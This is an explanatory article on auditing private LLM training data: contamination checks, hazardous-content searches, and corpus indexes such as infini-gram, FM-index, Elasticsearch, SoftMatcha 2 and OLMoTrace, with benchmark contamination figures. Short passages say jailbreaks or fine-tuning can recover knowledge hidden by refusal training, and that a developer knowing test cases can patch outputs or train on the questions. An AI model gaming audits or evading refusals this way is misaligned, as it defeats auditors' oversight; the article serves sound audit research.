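# Searching AI training data without releasing it: corpus indexes and confidential queries

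## Why auditors want to search training data and developers keep it private

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It learns to do this from a corpus, the text its developer trains it on, and much of what it can later recall or get wrong depends on what the corpus contained. Developers rarely publish the corpus, so auditors, the outside parties who examine a model on behalf of a government, a customer or the public, have questions about data they cannot read. Two methods can partly substitute for publication. The first is an index, a data structure built once over a corpus so that later searches need not read all of it. The second is a confidential query, in which the developer runs the auditor's question on the private corpus and the auditor receives only the agreed answer.

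Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, uses mostly web pages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) notes that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 80% of the data for OpenAI's GPT-3. It also reports that Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has 15.2 trillion tokens of training data. A person reading 250 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 115,000 years to read them all.

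*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents the training data of the Apertus models unusually fully. It describes five pretraining stages that begin with general web text in 1,811 languages, gradually raise the share of mathematics and code, and end with additions such as Wikipedia, parallel translations and worked tasks. The source datasets were larger than the data used to train the models. Those for the first stage held about 8.6 trillion tokens, and the larger model was trained on 5 trillion of them, so a page in the source data may never have reached the model.

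After pretraining, the team trained on about 225 billion tokens of material rich in long documents, then on about 3.8 million examples of instructions with suitable responses, and finally on preference data, which mark some responses as better than others. Test questions can enter the training data at any of these stages. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared their candidate instruction data with the tests they planned to use, they found hundreds of test problems with the instructions translated and the mathematics unchanged. A search of the pretraining corpus would not have covered that data, so an auditor has to specify which stage she is asking about.

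### Two questions about a test result

Auditors mostly judge a model by testing it, so the first thing they need to know about its training data is whether it contained the test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. If a model scores 90% on a chemistry exam, auditors can't tell from the score whether it is good at chemistry or is reproducing an exam from its training data.

Finding a test question in the corpus gives auditors a reason to distrust a score, but they can't tell from that alone how wrong the score is. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that the translated problems would have inflated their results. Yet when they trained their smaller model on one public set of instruction data, with and without the samples that matched test questions, most scores barely changed; on one version of MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, the score went from 0.187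 to 0.176.

Auditors also want to know whether the corpus held hazardous content, meaning text that could help someone cause mass harm, such as technical detail on biological or chemical weapons. Here a test errs in the opposite direction, by understating what the model knows. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may decline every question about nerve agents even if it could answer them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) collects evidence that the knowledge often survives this training. Users can recover it with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) or by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a small number of new examples. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it up.

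An auditor who can fine-tune the model can look for the hidden knowledge directly, so Altemir Mariñas and colleagues' conclusion that analysing and curating the training data is "the only reliable approach" to safety seems too strong. But if she finds nothing, she has learned only that this attempt failed. Searching the corpus would give her separate evidence about whether the model had the material to learn from.

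Suppose an auditor has written 500 questions to measure a model's knowledge of biology and has never published them. The developer keeps its training corpus of 15 trillion tokens private. The corpus may still contain some of the questions. She may have adapted some from a textbook or a forum, a colleague may have posted a few, and an earlier test run on the developer's own service may have left copies in its logs. For each question, the auditor wants to know whether the corpus contains it or its answer. But she would rather not hand over the list, because the developer could then train on it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, call this risk "teaching to the test" and say a secure arrangement could remove it.

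### What testing the model alone can settle

At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading proprietary systems relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they guess which ones matter and miss failures on the rest. Auditors also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

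To remedy this, they propose two further kinds of access. White-box access opens the model's weights and internal computations. "Outside-the-box" access covers material surrounding the model, such as code, documentation, internal test results and training data. Their case for opening the data rests largely on earlier dataset audits. Two of these, by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training sets. Outsiders could do those audits because they had access to the data, but they cannot tell whether closed corpora are any cleaner.

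*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which yields concrete evidence about the particular system, lets the auditor repeat queries easily, and shows how the system would behave in practice. A corpus search, by contrast, cannot show what the finished model will do. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs stronger access, but contamination looks like a good candidate because it happens during training and leaves only traces in the model's outputs.

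How faint those traces are is now easier to judge. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, present a contamination test that needs nothing except the model's guesses at the next token. It goes like this:

1. Take a document from the dataset in question, give the model the text up to some point, and record whether its guess is the token that really comes next.
2. Ask again, this time with short extracts from three similar documents of the same dataset placed in front.
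3. Count the positions where the extracts turned a wrong guess into a right one (g) and those where they turned a right guess into a wrong one (h).

If the dataset was not in the corpus, the extracts supply useful hints and g is much larger than h. If it was, the hints help less and can disrupt a continuation the model has memorised. The contamination score is the share of changes that are for the worse, h / (h + g). Only about one position in ten changes, so the method tests positions where a phrase in the document also occurs in the extracts. It tests at most 16 positions in each of 100 documents and queries each position twice, for up to 3,200 queries per dataset.

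Lau and colleagues tried this on 19 versions of open-weight models with known training data, 11 with only pretraining and 8 with further training. On the 11 pretrained-only versions, the score separated datasets in the corpus from datasets outside it with an average AUC of 0.952. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dataset from inside scores higher than one from outside; guessing gives 0.5.) With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, the method identified 116 of 129 datasets that were in the corpus and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that were not. The best rival black-box method identified 51.

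Most of the outside datasets were newer than the models, so the score might reflect the age or style of the text rather than whether a model trained on it. A classifier that used only the text, without a model, reached an AUC of 0.718. But when a small model was fine-tuned on one of two datasets, and then on the other instead, the high score followed whichever one it had trained on, which is fairly convincing evidence that the score does reflect training.

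A score for a whole dataset is of limited use to the auditor with 500 questions, and the results for single documents are much worse. The AUC falls to 0.780, and at a 5% false alarm rate the method catches about 17% of the documents that were in the corpus. If 100 of her questions had leaked, she would flag about 17 of them along with about 20 clean ones, and could not tell which were which. She would also have sent large parts of her questions to the developer's servers, which she wanted to avoid.

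Commercial models are even harder to test. Lau and colleagues queried five through their providers' interfaces (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and got no clear result from any. Without the extracts, the two Claude models replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document about 93% of the time, which made their scores meaningless. On the others, datasets that were likely to be in the corpus scored close to texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues attribute this to strong models already guessing so many tokens correctly that few changes remain to count. If they are right, the method becomes less sensitive as models improve. It also requires the caller to write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature that some providers have withdrawn.

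The paper acknowledges that black-box evidence alone cannot prove that a developer used specific data. Its method produces a statistical estimate, while a search returns a document, such as a forum post with question 212 and its answer underneath. The auditor can read the post and judge whether it gives the answer away, and the developer can check the post against its own records.

### Why developers keep the corpus private

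EleutherAI, a research group that has tried queries on a private training set, lists the usual worries as the privacy of users and of people in the data, the security of the system, and the loss of valuable intellectual property. Beers and Toner give much the same list and call the concerns legitimate.

The choice and proportions of the data are as much a trade secret as the text itself. To choose among web datasets, the Apertus team ran eight trial trainings of 100 billion tokens each on a small model, and a competitor who obtained a private corpus would benefit from such work without doing it. Publishing a corpus can also expose personal data. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that researchers have extracted names, contact details and social security numbers from GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Even the Apertus developers, who planned to be open from the start, masked only e-mail addresses, IP addresses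 and bank account numbers, and they left mathematics and code unmasked because their pattern matching produced too many false positives there. Publication can also be a security risk, because any weapons instructions in the corpus would become available to every reader.

Neither list mentions copyright liability, but it gives developers a clear reason to keep training data private. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over the use of its articles in training, and a searchable corpus would show other publishers whether they had a case. Casper and colleagues expect that auditors may need the data to decide such questions, but that argument is unlikely to persuade a developer that could be sued.

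Making a corpus fit to publish can also make it worse for training. The Apertus team removed every site that had opted out of AI crawling and lost roughly 8% of its English tokens. When it dropped instruction data with restrictive licences from a trial mixture, the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 0.538 to 0.391, though several other scores held steady or rose.

Beers and Toner think technology has weakened the case for secrecy, and that developers can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses. The trials behind this view were modest. The one involving Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used GPT-2 and biology questions from a public dataset, in place of a model and questions that would be secret in practice.

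### From full release to nothing

A developer has several options between publishing the corpus and saying nothing about it, and they differ in what the auditor could learn about her 500 questions.

| The developer offers | The auditor receives | What she learns about the 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The corpus, or scripts that rebuild it | Which ones are there, if she can search 15 trillion tokens |
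| A sample | A random portion of the documents | Roughly how many leaked, but not which |
| A written summary | A description of the sources | Which sources might contain them |
| A public search index | Matches for whatever she types in | Which ones match, at the price of typing them in |
| Confidential queries | The agreed answers | Whatever the agreed query covers |
| Nothing | At most a token count | Nothing |

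Apertus is at the top of this range, with public scripts that recreate its pretraining data. The report on its successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), breaks down the long-document stages by dataset, including one that contributed 8,100 tokens to a step of many billions. Most developers are near the bottom. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, makers of open-weight models often reveal little about their data beyond the number of tokens.

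A sample is good for estimating how common something is but poor for showing that it is absent. Earlier researchers studied 1% of Common Crawl. If 100 of the auditor's questions had leaked, each into a single document, a 1% sample would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing all of them.

A summary describes sources ("web pages, filtered for quality"), but the auditor is asking about particular documents, and she has to take the developer's word that the summary is accurate. Even an honest developer may not know whether its data contains something it has never searched for. The Apertus team found the translated test problems by running a matching program over its own data, and the abuse material in public datasets went unnoticed until somebody looked for it.

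Confidential queries are meant to close that gap without releasing the data, and EleutherAI and the software nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated the basic procedure. An outside evaluator wrote a search for three biological agents and tested it on mock data. EleutherAI, acting as the developer, reviewed the code, ran it on the private dataset, and returned summary figures but not the documents. That dataset held a little over 200,000 documents, whereas a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would hold 15 billion documents if each averaged a thousand tokens.

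## Building an index over trillions of tokens

A program can read all of EleutherAI's 200,000 documents each time someone has a question. Doing the same with 15 trillion tokens is possible but slow. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) worked with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages whose 1.4 trillion tokens fill 6.7 terabytes (TB). A terabyte is a trillion bytes, and one byte holds one English letter. FineWeb-Edu takes up about 4.9 bytes a token, so 15 trillion tokens would fill about 73 TB. A disk that delivers 1.2 gigabytes a second would take 17 hours to read them once.

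A developer could check all 500 of the auditor's questions in one reading of the data, so answering a single fixed list doesn't require an index. But auditors also want to see the text around a match, or try another wording if there is no match. Without an index, each new search would take another 17 hours.

The simplest index would be a table of every string in the corpus with its count. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate that the table of five-token strings alone would take 28 TB for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and it couldn't be used to look up a string of twenty tokens. The suffix array, the FM-index and the inverted index avoid both problems by storing positions in the text instead of strings. The word "banana" can illustrate all three, with each letter standing for a token and $ marking the end of the text.

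### The suffix array

A suffix is what remains of a text from some position to the end. Sorted alphabetically, with $ before every letter, the seven suffixes of banana$ look like this:

| Row | Suffix | Starts at position | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | 7 | a |
| 2 | a$ | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana$ | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana$ | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana$ | 1 | $ |
| 6 | na$ | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana$ | 3 | a |

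The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 7, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The computer doesn't need to store the suffixes, because it can look up each one in the text from its position.

Suppose the query is "ana". Every occurrence of "ana" is the beginning of some suffix, and sorting has put those suffixes next to each other, in rows 3 and 4. The program finds them by binary search. It compares the query with the middle suffix in the list, discards the half that can't contain the row it is looking for, and repeats. It does this once for the first matching row and once for the last. The count is the width of the range, 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, and the position column shows where the matches are (4 and 2). Doubling the corpus adds one step to each search, so 44 steps are enough for 15 trillion tokens.

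Infini-gram, which Liu and colleagues built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies this to tokens. It stores each token as a two-byte number and each position as a five-byte pointer, for a total of 7 bytes a token. Liu and colleagues report this as 3.5 times the size of the dataset, counting the dataset as tokens of two bytes each. The ratio to the raw text is much lower. Yoneda and colleagues found that infini-gram's index of FineWeb-Edu took 9.9 TB for 6.7 TB of text, about 1.5 times as much.

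The index for the auditor's example would therefore take 15 trillion × 7 bytes, or about 105 TB. Two bytes can represent only 65,536 distinct tokens, so a developer whose tokenizer has a larger vocabulary would have to either use a third byte per token, raising the total to about 120 TB, or tokenise the text again with a smaller vocabulary.

Building the index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 48 hours on one machine with 128 processors and a terabyte of memory. The sorting program reads from scattered places in the text, so it needs the whole text in memory. Larger corpora have to be split into parts, called shards, of at most 500 billion tokens, and the search program adds up the counts from each. The example corpus would need 30 shards. At the same rate as RedPajama, indexing them would take one machine about three weeks, or eleven machines about two days.

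Counts from separate indexes can be added together, so a developer can build one index for each stage of training and search one or all of them. An auditor can then get a count for instruction data alone. If the developer later removes documents from the corpus, it can index only those documents and subtract their counts, without sorting the rest again. The only requirement is that all the indexes use the same tokenizer.

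The finished index stays on disk, and counting how often a string appears in RedPajama takes under 20 milliseconds on average. Counting a 1,000-token string takes about as long as counting a five-token one, because fetching data from the disk takes far longer than comparing strings. Infini-gram can also return the documents that contain a string or satisfy a condition such as "(A or B) and (C or D)".

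### The FM-index

A suffix array is larger than the text it indexes. The FM-index, a structure popular in genetics that Ferragina and Manzini published in 2000, is smaller than the text and can be stored in place of it.

It starts from the last column of the table, which reads a, n, n, b, $, a, a. Nothing comes before banana$, so row 5 gets the end mark. This rearrangement of the text is called the Burrows–Wheeler transform. It compresses well because it groups letters by what follows them. In English, for example, most suffixes that begin with "he " have a "t" before them, so the column contains long runs of "t".

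The column also keeps enough order to be searchable. The first n in it is the same letter of the text as the n that begins the first n-suffix, the second n belongs to the second n-suffix, and so on, because both lists follow the order of whatever comes after the n. A program can use this to search for "ana" from back to front:

1. Take the last letter, a. Suffixes that begin with a fill rows 2 to 4.
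2. Look at the letters before those suffixes, which are n, n and b. The two n's are the first and second in the column, so they lead to the first and second suffixes that begin with n, in rows 6 and 7.
3. Look at the letters before rows 6 and 7, which are both a. They are the second and third a in the column, so they lead to the second and third suffixes that begin with a, in rows 3 and 4.

The range is two entries wide, which agrees with the suffix array. The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus.

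The program now has the rows but not their positions in the text. To save space, an FM-index stores only a sample of the positions, for example those of rows 1, 4 and 7. The program can look up row 4's position, which is 2. Row 3's position isn't stored, so the program steps back one letter. That letter is the second n in the column, which leads to row 7. Row 7 starts at position 3, so row 3 starts at position 4. The program can recover any passage of the text, one letter at a time, by stepping back repeatedly.

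Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Infini-gram mini* to index 83 TB of text, made up of two open training sets and seven months of Common Crawl. The largest earlier use on ordinary language that they found covered 13.4 GB. Indexing took the equivalent of one machine running for 99 days, and would have taken 19 hours with 137 machines. The index is 0.44 times the size of the raw text. It keeps one position in 32. Keeping almost none would reduce the ratio to 0.26, but each match would take more steps. At a ratio of 0.44, the index for the 73 TB example corpus would be about 32 TB.

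Xu and colleagues describe their index as 7% of the size of an ordinary suffix array, but that figure overstates the saving over infini-gram. They take the suffix array to be six times the size of the raw text, which fits a design that stores the text plus a five-byte pointer for every byte of it. Infini-gram stores one pointer per token instead. Yoneda and colleagues measured its index at 1.5 times the size of the raw text, which makes Xu and colleagues' index a little less than a third of the size of infini-gram's.

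The smaller index is slower. In a 17 TB corpus, counting a string of ten characters takes 0.4 seconds and counting one of 1,000 characters takes 25 seconds. Recovering a passage of 3,000 characters takes about 4.5 seconds, compared with milliseconds for infini-gram. This is fast enough for an auditor with 500 queries, which would take about three and a half hours even at 25 seconds each. A more serious drawback is that infini-gram mini can't efficiently find documents that contain two given strings. It would have to convert every match of both strings from a row in the index to a position in the text, and common strings have millions of matches.

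Infini-gram mini works on the raw characters, so it can find a string that begins in the middle of a word, while infini-gram finds only strings that split into the same tokens as the text. Neither finds a passage that differs from the query by even one comma.

### The inverted index

An inverted index resembles the index at the back of a book. For each word it lists the places where the word occurs. With letters as words, the index for "banana" is:

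- a: 2, 4, 6
- b: 1
- n: 3, 5

To find the phrase "ana", the program looks for an "a" with an "n" one place later and another "a" one place after that, and finds matches starting at positions 2 and 4. If the lists also record document numbers, the program can easily combine conditions, such as finding documents with both "phosgene" and "synthesis" by keeping those that appear on both words' lists.

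Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, uses an index of this kind. In the set-up that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues chose for Apertus, it strips out web formatting, changes capitals to lower case and removes accents before it makes the lists, so a search for "resume" also finds "Résumé". It can also match misspelled words and allow gaps in a phrase. With a gap of one word, "climate change" also matches "climate and change". This flexibility makes long phrases slow to search for. In the team's tests of phrases from 1 to 300 words, search time rose with length.

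A search needs a string to look for, so it can't answer questions such as which ten-token string is most common in a corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that in the Pile, a public training set, it is a dash repeated ten times. The paper's toolset, WIMBD, combines an Elasticsearch index with map-reduce, a counting method in which many processors each count one piece of the corpus and then add up their totals. One machine with 224 processors ran the counts on ten corpora totaling over 35 TB, including web pages, scientific papers, image captions and code.

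Some counts require holding too much data in memory. Comparing every document in C4, a cleaned set of web pages, with every other to find duplicates would take more than 800 gigabytes. WIMBD instead keeps a short fingerprint of each document and treats documents with the same fingerprint as copies, though it can occasionally mistake two different texts for copies. Using this method, Elazar and colleagues found that about half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates, so a count of 40 may not mean 40 independent sources.

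It is less clear how much of the 35 TB WIMBD can search, as opposed to count. Xu and colleagues say it has an Elasticsearch index of all 35 TB, while Altemir Mariñas and colleagues mention C4, RedPajama and the Pile and say their own 8.6 trillion tokens are four times the earlier total.

The Apertus index is the largest of this kind with a detailed account of the computing it used. It took 7,741 node-hours, including searches, trial runs and tuning. A node-hour is one hour on one supercomputer node, which here had four processors and four graphics chips. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues put the total at less than 0.1% of the computing that trained the models. The individual build times add up to about 755 hours, so most of the node-hours probably went on getting the system to work. The supercomputer couldn't run the official Elasticsearch package, and the team had to build its own and turn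 off a feature that speeds up reading from disk.

The build was limited to about 10,000 documents a second because Elasticsearch accesses the disk twice for every document, however short. The team indexed English web pages and code at roughly that rate. If the example corpus has 15 billion documents, indexing it at that rate would take 17 days. The main set of European-language pages was slower, at only 589 documents a second. The team attributes this to the variety of accents and alphabets, but it also checked all of those pages for duplicates, which it reports slowed the build. Without the check, it indexed European text at 1,932 documents a second.

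Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report indexes 1.1 to 2.8 times the size of the data, and 1.3 times for English. The ratio is probably to compressed files, because the team kept its data in Parquet, a file format that usually compresses text. The English data took 12.7 TB for 4.8 trillion tokens, or only 2.6 bytes a token, about half the figure for FineWeb-Edu. At the same index size per token, the example corpus would need an index of about 52 TB. Xu and colleagues, however, put an Elasticsearch index at about twice the size of the raw text, which would be about 146 TB for the example corpus. Settings such as whether the index keeps its own copy of each document could account for part of the difference.

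The Apertus index covers 8.6 of the models' 15.2 trillion training tokens, namely the source data for the first stage of pretraining.

### Finding near matches

Exact search can miss most of the text an auditor is looking for. In FineWeb-Edu, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. SoftMatcha 2, from researchers in Japan, finds both phrases with one query.

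SoftMatcha 2 represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses have similar lists. It swaps the words of the query for similar ones, building each variant one word at a time and dropping those that don't occur in the corpus. If no document contains a certain variant of "olympics gold", it doesn't extend that variant with "medalist". This avoids searching for every combination, of which there are about 10 trillion for a ten-word query with 20 candidates for each word. SoftMatcha 2 also allows extra and missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger one for words that carry more meaning.

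Even so, one query can take thousands of exact lookups, so each has to be very fast. Searching an ordinary suffix array means reading from the disk at nearly every step of the binary search. SoftMatcha 2 stores a sorted list of all short strings up to a fixed length and keeps a thinned-out copy in memory, which it uses to narrow the search to one small block before reading from the disk. On FineWeb-Edu, it finished 95% of exact searches within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for infini-gram on the same machine. It finished 95% of near-match searches within 278 milliseconds.

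The index needs 21.6 TB of disk to reach this speed. That includes the text and is 3.2 times the size of the raw text alone. An index of the example corpus would need about 236 TB. Building the 21.6 TB index took 54 hours, slightly less than the 61 hours infini-gram needed in the same test.

The test queries had at most ten tokens, so an auditor would have to cut a long exam question into pieces. SoftMatcha 2 also compares words one to one, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". Its scores reflect how similarly words are used, which can differ from how similar their meanings are. For a query about an Olympic gold medalist, it scores "olympics silver medalist" at 85% and "olympic gold medallist" at 82%, so a person has to read the near matches before counting them.

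### Tracing a model's answer to the training data

An auditor may also start with a worrying answer from the model and no idea what in the corpus could explain it. She can't search for the whole answer, because it is unlikely to occur word for word, and she doesn't know which parts of it do. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds those parts. Ai2 offers it to the public for its OLMo models, using an infini-gram index of all the text they trained on. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that text contains 4.6 trillion tokens, of which 36 billion come from the stages after pretraining.

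OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. For each position in the answer, find the longest string that starts there and occurs in the training data. Strings may not continue past a full stop or a line break. Discard any that lie inside a longer one.
2. Keep the most distinctive strings, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each string and keeps the strings with the lowest results, which tend to be long and contain rare words.
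3. Fetch up to ten documents for each string, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge strings that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, a standard score for how many words two texts share, which gives rare words more weight.

In step 1, the suffix array lets the program find the longest match from each position with one lookup, instead of trying one word, then two, then three. Suppose the answer continues "nab" and the corpus is "banana". The search doesn't find "nab", but it ends between row 6 (na$) and row 7 (nana$), where "nab" would be in sorted order. Because the list is sorted, the suffix that shares the longest beginning with "nab" must be one of these two neighbours. Both share "na", so "na" is the longest match.

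Across 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens, the tool took 4.5 seconds per answer. Nearly all of that time was spent on disk access. For each token in an answer, the tool runs a binary search of about 40 steps in each of 12 shards, with two disk reads per step, for a total of about 960 reads.

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents at the top of the list "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on what the model wrote. In one of their examples, the model wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace displayed ten documents with those words. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from thousands of other pages that put it differently. If Ai2 had removed any one of the ten before training, the answer would almost certainly have been the same. In another example, a line of arithmetic that ends in 210 occurs word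 for word in the instruction data, but a model that can do arithmetic could produce that line without having seen it.

When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the results, it judged only 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant to the conversation. The highlighting can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), which reimplements the method, points out that step 4 can join two overlapping strings into one that doesn't occur in the corpus.

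Conversely, a document may have influenced a model's output even if OLMoTrace didn't find it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, so on passages of more than 15 tokens only short, common fragments still matched, and the true source no longer ranked first. On a standard ranking measure, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below the rival method.

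Showing that a document caused an answer would require retraining the model without it, or estimating the effect of doing so. Influence functions make such estimates, but Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace establishes only that certain words were in the training data. This may be enough for an auditor who asks whether the model had the material to learn from.

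### Choosing an index, and what it costs

| System | Searches for | Index size | Build | Speed | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | Exact strings, and/or conditions | 7 bytes a token: 3.5 × tokenised text, about 1.5 × raw text | 1.4 trillion tokens in 2 days on one machine | Under 20 ms a count | 5 trillion tokens in four corpora |
| Infini-gram mini | Exact strings | 0.44 × raw text | 83 TB in 99 machine-days | 0.4 to 25 s a count in the 17 TB corpus | 83 TB |
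| WIMBD | Words, phrases, Boolean conditions; also full counts | About 2 × raw text, by Xu and colleagues' estimate | A 224-processor machine and an Elasticsearch cluster | Each full count reads the whole corpus | 35 TB in ten corpora |
| Apertus index | Words, loose phrases, misspellings, Boolean conditions | 1.1 to 2.8 × stored files, probably compressed | 7,741 node-hours with trials and searches | Slower for longer phrases | 8.6 trillion tokens |
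| SoftMatcha 2 | Exact strings and near matches | 3.2 × raw text, including the text | 1.4 trillion tokens in 54 hours on one machine | 0.34 ms exact, 278 ms near (95% of searches) | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| OLMoTrace | Parts of a model's answer | An infini-gram index, about 32 TB at 7 bytes a token | As for infini-gram | 4.5 s an answer | 4.6 trillion tokens |

The speeds come from different machines and different queries, so only the comparison between SoftMatcha 2 and infini-gram is like for like.

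Infini-gram is the best choice for an auditor who wants to know how often a fixed string occurs, because it is fast and exact and shows the surrounding text immediately. If the developer's main objection is disk space, infini-gram mini gives the same counts with a third of the storage, but it is slower and can't combine conditions. Most of the questions about biological and chemical weapons in later sections need combined conditions and tolerance for differences in spelling and capitalization, so an inverted index suits them best. Of these systems, only SoftMatcha 2 is designed to find a question that may have been lightly reworded. None of them can match a sentence with its translation, although they would still match any mathematics that the translation leaves unchanged.

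A developer can build more than one index. An infini-gram index and an infini-gram mini index of the example corpus together take about 137 TB.

The Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science department, reports that storing an index of Internet-size text with earlier methods would cost around $500,000 a month. If that means an index of all of Common Crawl, which Xu and colleagues put at roughly 1,000 TB, and the index is six times as large as the text, the price is about $83 per terabyte per month. At that price, a 105 TB infini-gram index of the example corpus costs about $9,000 a month and a 32 TB infini-gram mini index about $2,700. Indexes of a corpus ten times the size would cost ten times as much to store. That is still very little for a company that trains models on trillions of tokens, so storage cost seems a weak reason not to build an index.

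Scale is no longer an obstacle either. Xu and colleagues, a university group working with Ai2, have indexed 83 TB, more than the example corpus would fill. Ai2 keeps an index of a model's entire training data online for anyone to use. The Apertus experience suggests that engineers' time is the larger expense, since the trials and tuning seem to have used far more computing than the final builds. No developer of a closed model has published the cost of indexing its own corpus, which may be scattered over more systems and formats than a public one. Even if that raised the cost severalfold, it would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training. The most serious remaining reason not to index a corpus is that a searchable index contains the text, or enough to rebuild it, and so needs the same protection as the corpus itself.

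## Checking whether test questions are in the corpus

An index can only look up strings, so an auditor has to turn each of her 500 questions into strings. Searching for a whole question will miss a copy that differs by a single comma, while searching for a few words may return thousands of unrelated pages. Auditors usually compromise by cutting the question into overlapping pieces and checking how many of them occur in the corpus.

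### Scoring a question

Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to do this for public benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which part of the test item to search. They search the question, because the answer may be a single letter or number that occurs everywhere. For reading tests they search the passage that the model has to read.
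2. Cut that text into strings of 50 characters, with a new string starting at each word.
3. Look up each string and record whether it occurs in the corpus at least once.
4. Work out the share of strings that occur. They call an item clean if the share is under 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more.
5. Read the text around the matches to see what the corpus really contains.

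One example is a question whose answer is DNA ligase: "Which enzyme joins the short pieces of new DNA that form on the lagging strand when a cell copies its genome before it divides?" The question has 24 words and 127 characters, which is long enough for 15 strings of 50 characters, one starting at each of the first 15 words. The first is "Which enzyme joins the short pieces of new DNA tha" and the second is "enzyme joins the short pieces of new DNA that form".

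Suppose that exactly one page in the corpus contains the question, perhaps with small changes.

| Wording on the page | Strings found | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 15 of 15 | 100% | Dirty |
| "divides" becomes "splits" | 14 of 15 | 93% | Dirty |
| "new" becomes "fresh" | 7 of 15 | 47% | Suspicious |
| "new" becomes "fresh" and "when" becomes "as" | 0 of 15 | 0% | Clean |

The first eight strings each contain "New", the eighth word, and the rest all contain "When", the sixteenth. In ordinary English, a word and the space after it are about six characters long, so a 50-character string covers about eight words. Changing one word in every eight can therefore stop every string from matching, although a human reader would recognise the question at once.

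The search is also case-sensitive, so a copy in capitals would score zero. The matching strings can come from different documents, so a question made up of stock phrases could score as dirty when its parts appear on separate pages.

Checking 500 questions at 15 strings each takes 7,500 lookups. Xu and colleagues measured 1.7 seconds to look up a 50-character string in a 17 TB corpus, so running all the lookups one after another would take about three and a half hours.

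### How many benchmark questions are on the web

Xu and colleagues applied this rule to 24 benchmarks, sampling 1,000 items at random from each of the larger ones. They searched the Pile, whose text runs to 2020; DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages up to 2022; and Common Crawl's monthly crawls from 2025. They publish the results in an online bulletin, Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which covers six of those crawls, up to June. The table shows the percentage of dirty items for some of the benchmarks.

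| Benchmark | Subject | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Lowest 2025 crawl | Highest 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 13.2 | 28.4 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.1 | 11.9 |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | 10.8 | 15.6 | 12.2 | 30.2 |
| SQuAD | Reading | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 |
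| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 40.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AIME 2024 could not have been in the two older collections, because their text predates the exam. The exam has 30 questions, so 40% is 12 questions, and 2.7% of GPQA's 448 questions is also 12.

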